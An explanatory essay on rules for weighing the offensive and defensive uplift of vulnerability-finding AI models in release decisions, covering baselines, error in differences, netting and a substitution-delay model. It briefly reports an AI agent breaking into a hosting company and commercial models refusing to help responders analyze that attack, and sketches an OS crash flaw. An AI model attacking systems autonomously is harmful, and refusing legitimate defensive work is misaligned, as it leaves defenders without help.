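# Rules for combining offensive and defensive AI uplift in release decisions

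## The two estimates and the decision they feed

An AI model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both attackers, who use the flaws to break into computers, and defenders, who fix the flaws. Whoever decides whether to release such a model has to estimate both the harm the release would add and the harm it would prevent. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns these two estimates into a decision. The simplest rule subtracts one estimate from the other, while stricter ones put avoiding catastrophe ahead of everything else, and two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

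### One flaw, two uses

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner does not want, such as crash, leak data or run the outsider's commands. An attacker writes an exploit, which is code or input that triggers the mistake. The program's maintainers write a patch, which removes it. Both jobs start with finding and understanding the mistake.

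*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw was in code that tracks which parts of a network message have arrived. The code checked whether the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could crash the machine remotely by sending a starting number so extreme that the code's arithmetic overflowed. An attacker who reads this explanation learns roughly what message to send, and a maintainer learns which check is missing.

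Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and Carlini and colleagues report that the same gains made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. The two abilities need not improve equally, though. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Opus 4.6, as far better at fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

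*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI systems on both attacking and repairing the same 209 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The system running GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and the one running Claude Opus 4.7 in 167 attacks and 120 repairs. Only the system running GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair, with 175 repairs and 161 attacks, a difference small enough to be chance. It made about as many repairs as the GPT-5.5 system but 40 fewer successful attacks. On five further software environments whose flaws were not public, repair scores were higher in two and attack scores in three. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore has no general answer, even on matched tasks, and a release decision needs estimates for the particular model.

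After a vulnerability is discovered, attackers and defenders have different jobs. Defenders must secure everything they run, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. This asymmetry is central to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a study of AI and cyber conflict by CNAS, a Washington think tank. A patch also has to stop the attack without breaking the program, and then people have to install it. When Carlini and colleagues published, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities they had found still had no patch. Heldt and colleagues ran 524 checks on defensive work that had already stopped the original exploit, though some of that work may have been unfinished. In 92 of those checks, another exploit got through.

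Biology raises the same question, because methods that could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen also speed up vaccine design. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers reversed the objective of a drug-discovery model so that it selected for toxicity instead of against it. Within hours, they had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

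### What the estimates measure

Heldt and colleagues counted the successful attacks and repairs that AI systems made on their own, and they note that this differs from how much better people perform with AI's help. The counts are therefore not yet estimates of uplift. *Offensive uplift* is how much more harm attackers can do with the model than without it, and *defensive uplift* is how much more harm defenders can prevent with the model than without it. If a criminal gang does $10 million of damage a year with its existing tools and $13 million with the model, the offensive uplift is $3 million a year, even if the model carried out every break-in.

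A controlled trial can measure such differences by having some people attempt a security task with the model and others attempt it with a search engine or older tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, lists this among the available methods. A trial measures a difference in performance, and estimating harm from that difference requires further assumptions. It also covers only the people who took part. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) expects AI to affect different groups of attackers and defenders differently. He therefore separates state hacking teams from criminals, thrill seekers and disgruntled insiders, and large companies with round-the-clock security staff from small ones that cannot afford them. A single figure for offensive or defensive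 uplift combines the effects on many such groups.

The estimate also depends on what "without it" means, because an attacker without this model still has other tools. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds over a stated baseline, such as existing tools or rival models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much openly available models add to the risk from closed models or from older technology such as web search. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes as its baseline a world where attackers use no language models. A model slightly better than a rival already on sale may add very little risk relative to that rival, yet look alarming relative to a world without language models. Both figures are valid, so a decision-maker who doesn't state the baseline can choose whichever one supports the decision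 they prefer.

The baseline also changes over time. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in internal evaluations in 2025 that openly downloadable models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and it later measured narrower gaps. AISI adds that these gaps do not predict whether open models will match the best models' more recent jumps. If they do, an ability that only one company can supply today may be free to anyone within a year, and the marginal risk of releasing it would then be close to zero.

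That reasoning has a well-known weakness. Small marginal increases can add up to a large total, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If each of twenty releases raises yearly losses by 2 percent over the one before, each increase looks negligible, but together they raise losses by almost half.

Both estimates have to use the same baseline, whatever it is. If a rival's model already gives attackers most of the help the new one would, it probably gives defenders a good deal of help too, so the defensive uplift shrinks along with the offensive uplift. An easy mistake is to measure risk against the rival's model and benefit against having no model at all, which makes any release look better than it is.

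### Four ways to release

Both uplifts depend on who gets the model and on what terms, and most disputed release decisions are choices among four options.

A developer can *withhold* the model from everyone outside its organization, or release it to *defenders first*, giving selected defenders access for a period while the public has none. Anthropic did the latter in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. Early access is meant to separate defensive uplift from offensive uplift. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of the choice, describes public release as equipping both attackers and defenders, an embargo as holding both back, and early access as giving defenders an advantage.

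Under *general release with safeguards*, anyone may use the model, but it runs on the developer's servers. The developer can train it to refuse clearly abusive requests, watch for suspicious activity and block output. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) includes all three measures. OpenAI concedes there that no system can prevent all misuse without badly hurting defensive work, since attack and defense often rely on the same knowledge. It therefore planned a program to give qualified defenders access to stronger capabilities than other users get, which combines general release with the defenders-first approach.

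The last option is *open weights*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model on their own machines. Defenders gain because they can adapt the model and keep sensitive data in-house. Attackers gain because they can strip out the safeguards and nobody monitors their use. The developer cannot take the weights back, as Kapoor and colleagues stress, but it can start with a narrow release and widen it later.

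*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the relevant question is often which channel to release a model through, rather than whether to release it at all. Its example is GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

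### Why the estimates do not settle the choice

Even good estimates don't settle the release decision by themselves. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, but that even then the answer depends on the decision-maker's tolerance for risk. Tse and colleagues expect different actors to reach different conclusions about the same model, partly because their tolerance for risk differs.

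*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out the questions that remain after the estimates are made: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of this. None of these questions is about what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues add that choosing a criterion for acceptable risk may reflect an ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit.

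Part of the disagreement can come from how people define "risk". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organizations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, counts only the probability and severity of harm. Defensive uplift can therefore be part of the risk assessment from the start under ISO 31000, but under Guide 51 it comes in later, if at all, when someone decides how much risk to accept.

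An invented example shows how much two people can agree on and still disagree about release. A developer has a model that finds software vulnerabilities and is considering three of the four options. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and all figures are relative to withholding the model.

| Release option | Harm prevented per year | Ordinary damage added per year | Added yearly chance of catastrophe | Loss if the catastrophe happens |
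|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Defenders first | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| General release with safeguards | 12 | 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

The harm prevented is the defensive uplift. The offensive uplift consists of ordinary damage and the catastrophe. Ordinary damage is the steady losses from crimes such as theft and extortion. The catastrophe represents something like an attack that knocks out power and payments across a continent and costs a trillion dollars. It is a *tail risk*, the chance of a rare outcome whose harm far exceeds ordinary losses. Its size is the same under both kinds of release, so only its probability differs. Withholding scores 0 because it is the baseline, and attacks continue under it with existing tools. Open weights would need figures covering many years, since nobody could end the release after a bad first year.

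Suppose two officials accept every number in the table. One sees general release as preventing $12 billion of harm and causing $6 billion of ordinary damage, with a remote chance of something worse. The other sees a company imposing a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster on people who never agreed to it. They disagree about the *exchange rate*, meaning how much prevented harm they require in return for one unit of added harm, and perhaps about whether any such rate should apply to a catastrophe. More testing will not settle these questions, though it would help if the officials disagreed about whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. An aggregation rule answers both questions in advance, where other people can see the answers and object.

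Two questions help to tell such rules apart, and changing the numbers in the table is a way of putting them.

To test whether a rule ever lets more benefit justify more risk, we can take a case in which it rejects general release and raise the harm prevented from 12 to 50, then to 500, while holding the damage and the chance of catastrophe fixed. If the verdict changes at some point, the rule does allow that tradeoff. If it never changes, no defensive estimate, however high, can lead the rule to approve the release, and effort spent refining that estimate is wasted.

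*Can a bad enough tail bar release whatever the benefit?* The catastrophe grows larger or more likely, and the benefit may grow with it, without limit. The question is whether a larger benefit could always reverse a verdict against release, since a worse tail leads to that verdict under almost any sensible rule. Under a *compensatory rule* it could, because enough benefit makes up for any amount of harm. Other rules set a point past which no benefit is enough to justify release.

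The answer to both questions can be yes under a single rule. For example, prevented harm might offset ordinary damage dollar for dollar while the chance of catastrophe is below a fixed limit, but offset nothing above that limit.

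## Putting attack and defense estimates into the same unit

The example above gives prevented and added harm in billions of dollars a year, but nobody observes either figure directly. A developer about to release a model has test scores, such as how many practice vulnerabilities the model exploited and how many it repaired. Converting those scores into dollars takes several steps for both attack and defense, most of which require judgment.

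### From a test score to a loss

The expected yearly loss from attacks is usually estimated by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss when it does. Here are invented figures for ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
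| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 4% |
| Loss per successful attack | $5 million | $5.5 million |
| Expected loss per year | $300 million | $660 million |

The offensive uplift is $360 million a year. A benchmark score bears most directly on the chance of success, which rises by a third. An analyst who changed that row alone would estimate the uplift at $100 million. The other $260 million comes from more gangs making more attempts for bigger payouts, which depends on how criminals respond to the model as well as on what it can do.

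For defense, suppose the same model helps maintainers fix 1,000 extra flaws a year. Suppose also that attackers would have exploited 2 percent of those flaws, causing $30 million of damage each time, and that the fix reaches users before the attack in 60 percent of these cases. The defensive uplift is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 × $30 million, which is also $360 million, so the two sides cancel. If attackers would have exploited only 1 percent, the defensive uplift is half as large and the release does more damage than it prevents. A repair benchmark can help estimate the number of extra fixes, but not the share of flaws that attackers would have exploited.

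Faster repair may also achieve little by itself. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which finding flaws and patching them are separate bottlenecks, and the number of attackers targeting a flaw can grow until it is patched. In one scenario, patching improves enough to keep up but discovery does not, and the attackers pull ahead.

### How experts fill the gaps

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed public attempt at the attack calculation. Its paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

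One method splits each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network and then moving from one machine to another. It generally keeps a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the chance of completing the first step, times the chance of completing the next one given success so far, and so on. Small gains at each step therefore compound. An attack with eight steps succeeds about 6 percent of the time if each step has a 70 percent chance of success, and 10 percent of the time if each has a 75 percent chance.

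Next they estimated every quantity for their baseline world without AI, using incident reports and crime statistics, and had a specialist review each set of figures. To test whether the reviews would catch mistakes, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

Benchmarks were linked to these quantities through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical judgments from specialists. The experts imagined a model that could reliably solve one benchmark task and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. They estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a given step. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report flaws.

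Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, each had to give about 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. A computer simulation combined the results by repeatedly picking an expert at random, drawing a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values together. The output is a spread of possible yearly losses.

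Consulting the panel of human specialists was too slow and expensive to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 stood in for them, playing five invented experts. On the scenario the human panel had also covered, its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger than the model's, in places by more than a factor of ten. A workshop summarized in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also identified the shortage of human experts as a problem, since few people know both AI development and the field at risk.

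With the best AI of late 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. They fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers, but part of the fall is probably an artifact, because they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off a long upper range lowers the average. None of the four quantities drove the increase in every scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures in decisions, and those figures predate Mythos Preview.

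Their calculation holds defenses fixed while attackers gain AI, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt it sooner, although BountyBench includes patching tasks. It therefore estimates only the added harm, and reading it as a net effect assumes that defensive uplift is zero. The Frontier Model Forum expects companies to weigh the benefits to defenders as well, so a company using this method would need a separate estimate of those benefits.

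On the attack side, the method also does not measure how much the number of attackers rises with the chance of success, though easier crimes presumably attract more criminals. If the two rise together, multiplying their separate averages underestimates the total.

One way around this is to ask experts to estimate the total directly, allowing for whatever the formula leaves out. Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both a step-by-step model and direct estimates in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and they studied worms that destroy or lock data. They assumed that openly available AI, with no safeguards, let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write the kind of exploit such a worm needs. Using the model, they estimated the added damage at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When they asked directly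 about total worm damage in 2026, the median expert estimate was about $15 billion without the new capability and $67 billion with it. The median estimate from superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, was $10 billion without it and $33 billion with it.

Halstead and Righetti consider those starting figures implausible. Only two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, have caused at least a billion dollars of damage since 2009, an average of around $1 billion a year. The experts' answers imply that AI multiplies losses by about 4.5, which would add $52 billion a year to a baseline of $15 billion but $3.5 billion to a baseline of $1 billion. A defensive benefit of $12 billion would outweigh the smaller increase and fall far short of the larger one. People making a release decision can therefore agree on the multiplier and still not know whether a model's benefits exceed its harms,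 unless they also have a baseline in dollars.

Murray and colleagues measure every kind of harm in dollars, which is a simplification because, as they acknowledge, cyberattacks can also injure and kill people. A common unit also doesn't determine how much prevented harm is needed to offset a given amount of added harm.

### Why the evidence on defense comes later

Researchers can test how much a model helps attackers before its release. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a research organization. In the trial, 157 people did a series of hacking exercises, half of them with AI and half without. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills.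 The effects on completing whole attacks were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. The participants used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models.

Prevented harm is much harder to test in advance. A developer can check whether a model repairs a flaw, but the benefit is an attack that doesn't happen, on somebody else's computer, months after release. Laboratory results on repair also depend heavily on how success is defined. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents attacked and defended in 23 contests. The defenders patched 54.3 percent of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers broke in through 28.3 percent. When success also required the defenders to keep the service running and stop every intrusion, the difference was no longer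 statistically significant.

Heldt and colleagues set an even harder test, in which the attacking agent could read each patch and try again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. Those rounds were part of continuing contests, so they are not independent trials, and real attackers will not always study a patch so closely. But an analyst has to choose a repair rate for the defensive calculation, and the rates in these experiments range from over half to almost zero.

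Slow patching and uneven access to AI tools further reduce how much a release helps defenders. The balance between attack and defense can also change over time. Halstead and Righetti expect a release of stronger models to raise the risk from worms in the short term (two weeks to three months). The longer-term effect could go either way, and they think defenders may begin to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as software checked with AI replaces older versions. An estimate for the first three months could therefore show net harm while an estimate for three years shows net benefit, so the attack and defense estimates have to cover the same period.

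Data collected after the release do not fully solve the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI's exact effect on the frequency of attacks is unknown, because better detection could also increase the number of recorded attacks. Attacks that a patch prevented are even harder to count because they leave no record.

### The error in a difference

Suppose the developer in the running example has done this for general release with safeguards. It estimates that release would prevent $12 ± 6 billion of harm a year and add $6 ± 4 billion of ordinary damage a year, where the figure after ± is one standard deviation.

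Catastrophic attacks need a separate estimate because these figures leave them out. SaferAI's method relies on experts' estimates of averages, which probably understates the total when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and SaferAI recommends modeling such disasters separately. Past incidents are little help in estimating that harm. The *Threat Modeling* page of GovAI, the research organization where Halstead and Righetti work, summarizes a report on attacks against the American power grid. A catastrophic attack there would leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, about ten thousand times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far.

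For ordinary damage, the best estimate of the net benefit is 12 − 6 = 6. Its error depends on the two separate errors and on their correlation, ρ, which measures how far the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction:

error of the difference = √(6² + 4² − 2 × ρ × 6 × 4)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the result is √52, or about 7.2. If ρ is 0.5, the result is √28, or about 5.3. The last column below assumes the errors follow a normal distribution.

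| Correlation of the errors | Net benefit | Chance that the net benefit is below zero |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6 ± 8.7 | 25% |
| 0 | 6 ± 7.2 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 6 ± 5.3 | 13% |

The correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. If the developer has overestimated how many attacks there are in the world, both figures are probably too high, and some of the error cancels when it subtracts one figure from the other. But if attackers adopt the model faster than expected and defenders adopt it more slowly, added harm is higher than estimated and prevented harm is lower, so the errors add together.

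The estimate of prevented harm is two standard deviations above zero and the estimate of added harm is one and a half, so the developer can be fairly confident that the model helps both defenders and attackers. It can't be confident which effect is larger, because subtracting added harm from prevented harm halves the best estimate from 12 to 6, while the error grows from 6 to 7.2 if the two errors are independent. These errors are modest by current standards, since Halstead and Righetti's 90 percent intervals span a factor of ten to a hundred.

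More testing of attacks would not help much here. Assuming the errors in the two estimates are independent, perfect tests confirming that the added harm was exactly 6 would lower the chance of a negative net benefit only from 20 to 16 percent. Confirming that the prevented harm was exactly 12 would lower it to 7 percent, but that is the figure a developer is least able to determine before release.

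## Subtracting expected harm from expected benefit

The most direct way to combine the two estimates is to subtract one from the other and choose the release option with the highest result:

score = expected harm prevented + other benefits − expected harm added

"Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion therefore counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. The table shows the running example in billions of dollars a year and subtracts expected harm from expected benefit, a rule called netting. The example leaves out other benefits, such as ordinary help with programming.

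| Release option | Harm prevented | Ordinary damage added | Expected loss from catastrophe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defenders first | 5 | 1 | 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 | 3.9 |
| General release with safeguards | 12 | 6 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 5 |

General release comes out ahead by only $1.1 billion. The two would tie if general release prevented $10.9 billion of harm instead of $12 billion, or if its yearly chance of catastrophe were 2.1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The developer's estimate of prevented harm has a margin of error of $6 billion either way, several times the size of the lead. Netting compares only the averages, so the size of the error doesn't affect the result.

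According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the definition of risk as probability multiplied by severity entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, likewise defines that risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. Cost-benefit analysis compares this expected harm with expected benefits. Ziosi and colleagues list it among the established techniques whose suitability for the most advanced AI remains largely untested.

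### What the subtraction assumes

Subtracting expected harm from expected benefit treats a dollar of harm as equally bad whether a bank or a rural hospital loses it. It also lets each dollar of benefit fully offset a dollar of harm, however large the amounts.

If the yearly chance of catastrophe under general release were 1 in 100, the score would be 12 − 6 − 10 = −4 and the rule would reject the release. Raising the prevented harm from 12 to 50 would lift the score to 34, and the rule would approve it. Netting is therefore a compensatory rule in which a large enough expected benefit can offset any expected harm.

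The multiplication also needs probabilities. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty, and that treating the probabilities as known is a simplification. It is often useful, for instance for a machine part with a long record of failures. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* says the model behind technological risk analysis treats probabilities as objective frequencies or tendencies, not degrees of belief. Nobody has a frequency for AI-assisted attacks that black out a continent, so the 1 in 1,000 in the table can only be a degree of belief.

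A developer can still subtract expected harm from expected benefit by averaging over the disagreement. Suppose the developer thinks the true chance under general release is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The average is 5.5 in 1,000, which gives an expected loss of 5.5 and a score of 0.5. If the chance under defenders first is uncertain in the same proportion, that option scores higher, at 3.45. The choice between the two options therefore depends on a number that no test can supply, yet the final score looks as precise as it would if someone had measured that number.

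### A model of whom restriction delays

The table covers a single year and treats attackers as one group. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies the same rule over time and to several groups, starting from the idea that restricting a model delays only those who cannot get a similar capability another way. If state hackers can steal or copy that capability before ordinary defenders can get it, restriction may delay the defenders more.

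In the model, a laboratory already has a dual-use AI system, and a social planner ranks four policies for it:

- controlled access, through the laboratory's servers or some other gate
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release of the weights
- immediate open weights with default safeguards
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions

Full withholding is not among them, and even the most restrictive policy allows some use.

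Besides the laboratory, there are three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, have the means to look for a substitute while access is restricted. Most opportunistic attackers don't, but their number grows as public access gets easier. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organizations, who can also find substitutes, though perhaps more slowly.

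Each search for a substitute succeeds at a constant rate λ, which covers every route: theft, leaks, copying a hosted model's behavior, buying access through a middleman, or waiting for a rival's release. The average wait is 1/λ. Commey sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. These values, like all the others in the model, are illustrative.

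The planner ranks the policies by welfare, W:

W = ∫ e^(−kt) × [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

The integral adds up benefits minus expected harms from the moment of the decision into the indefinite future. At each time t, b is the flow of benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control, and H is the expected flow of harm, which falls when defenders gain capability. The discount rate k makes later gains and losses count for less. I is a one-time expected loss, mainly from being unable to recall weights once people have copied them.

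In the simplest version, harm changes in proportion to capability:

H = background harm + α × attackers' capability − β × defenders' capability + opportunistic misuse

Commey calls the ratio ω = α/β the offense–defense exchange rate. If ω is 2, a unit of capability in the hands of sophisticated attackers causes twice as much harm as an equal unit prevents in the hands of defenders. A researcher could in principle measure ω. How much weight to give prevented harm relative to added harm is a separate value judgment. Commey weights the two equally by subtracting H from b, whatever the value of ω.

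### When release overtakes control

The first of the paper's formal results, Proposition 1, compares how long each group has the capability while access is restricted. A group that finds a substitute after T years keeps it from then on. Averaging over all possible values of T, and discounting, gives the share of the future in which the group has the capability:

share = λ / (λ + k)

To see why, suppose the future has a constant chance k per year of ceasing to matter. The share is then the probability that the group finds a substitute before that happens. This probability rises with λ, so restriction leaves sophisticated attackers with more access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. With Commey's rates and a k of 0.35, the shares are 73 percent for attackers and 67 percent for defenders.

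Proposition 2 is about what release adds by a particular date. After t years of restriction, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt). Release helps only in that case, so a model of usefulness q adds q × e^(−λt) on average. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more for the group that finds substitutes more slowly.

Under the baseline figures, it is somewhat more useful to attackers than to defenders (1.10 against 0.95), and whether defenders gain more from release than sophisticated attackers depends on the date. For roughly the first seven months after the decision, sophisticated attackers gain more. At one year, release has added 0.47 units to defenders and 0.43 to sophisticated attackers. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the whole of q at every date, because they have almost no chance of finding a substitute.

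The argument also works in reverse. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, at rates of 1.5 and 0.2. After a year, release has added 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders.

Proposition 3 shows when these delays are enough to change the decision. Under open release, sophisticated attackers have the model from the first day, so the harm they do with it doesn't depend on how fast they could have found a substitute. Controlled access prevents all of that harm if they would never find a substitute, and none of it if they would find one immediately. Since everything else in the comparison stays fixed, the advantage of control shrinks steadily as λ rises and can cross zero only once.

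Some invented figures show where the crossing lies. Suppose sophisticated attackers would do $10 billion of discounted harm with an openly released model. Suppose also that the remaining effects of open release, compared with control, are worth $4 billion in total. They include better defense and ordinary uses, minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. If attackers could never find a substitute, control would be better by $6 billion. The two policies tie when control prevents only $4 billion of the attackers' harm, which happens when they would have the capability for 60 percent of the discounted future anyway. Setting λ/(λ + k) equal to 0.6, with k at 0.35, gives

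λ* = 0.35 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.525 a year

or an average wait of 1.9 years. If attackers would find a substitute sooner than that on average, open release is better, and if later, control is. Were the remaining effects worth only $1 billion, the wait would have to be under four months.

The threshold may not exist. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses outweigh all the other effects of release, control is better even when sophisticated attackers already have a substitute. If the other benefits exceed $10 billion, open release is better even when those attackers would never find one. "They'll get it anyway" is therefore an incomplete argument for release, because it rules out only the added harm from sophisticated attackers, not opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses.

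### What the simulations found

For the full comparison, Commey assumes that harm grows more than proportionally with attackers' capability lead over defenders, and computes the best length for the early-access period. The table shows each policy's welfare at the baseline values and how often it ranked first across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share of combinations in which it ranks first |
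|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The scores are negative because they include harm that occurs under every policy, and only the differences between them matter. Defenders first leads by 0.045 at the baseline, which is much smaller than the typical gap of 0.227 between first and second place across the combinations. The best early-access period was 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so it is not a recommendation. Early access helps only if defenders deploy their fixes before attackers find a substitute.

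Safeguards were worth having even though skilled attackers can remove them. The baseline assumes they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13 percent. Minimal restrictions were best when there was very little opportunistic misuse to deter.

The percentages in the last column show how much of a chosen range of inputs favors each policy. They are not probabilities, and they change when the range does. With narrow bounds on the inputs, controlled access came first in 7.7 percent of combinations. With wide bounds it came first in 32.3 percent, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent. By choosing the bounds, an analyst could truthfully report either that controlled access is rarely the best policy or that it is best about a third of the time.

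Opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access both influenced the result more than the delay that gives the paper its title. The share of combinations favoring controlled access fell from 25.3 to 12.9 percent between the slowest and fastest quarters of attackers' substitution rates. It rose from 2.5 to 38.2 percent between the lowest and highest quarters of opportunistic misuse, and fell from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the benefits of wider access increased.

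Catastrophe enters the model through I, an input that Commey sets at 0 for controlled access, 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones. Each value is an expected loss, with probability already multiplied by size, so a frequent small loss and a very rare disaster could both produce 0.38, and the ranking would be the same.

If I for safeguarded open weights were 0.73 instead of 0.38, that policy would rank below controlled access. With the other inputs at their baseline values, this reversal cannot happen within the main simulation's range for I, which stops at 0.65, but it can within the wide range, which goes up to 0.90. The model's answer to whether the risk of catastrophe should prevent an open release therefore depends mostly on what the user assumes beforehand.

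Several of the other inputs have never been measured either, including the time a particular group needs to obtain and use a substitute model. Commey cites AISI's July 2026 finding that, on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, but that gap doesn't measure how long a particular group would need. For example, Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model eleven days after announcing it, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialized processors, which a small hospital doesn't have.

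It is just as unclear how much safeguards hinder defenders, but they did in at least one incident. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The response team tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the job on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. The 13 percent is a guess, because one incident isn't enough to estimate how often such refusals happen.

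### Compared with what?

Each option's score is a difference from a reference point. If a developer uses the same reference point for every option, changing it shifts all the scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose existing language models already prevent $8 billion more harm a year than they cause. Measured from a world without language models, withholding scores $8 billion, releasing to defenders first scores $11.9 billion, and general release scores $13 billion. General release still leads defenders-first release by $1.1 billion.

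The reference point matters when a developer checks only whether release scores above zero. With a 1-in-100 yearly chance of catastrophe, general release scores −4 relative to withholding. Relative to a world without language models, it scores +4, because the benefits of older models now count toward the new one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list human performance, the models available at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model as possible reference points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that developers do not consistently specify which one they use. For netting, the right comparison is with the other options open to the developer, including what would happen if it withheld the model.

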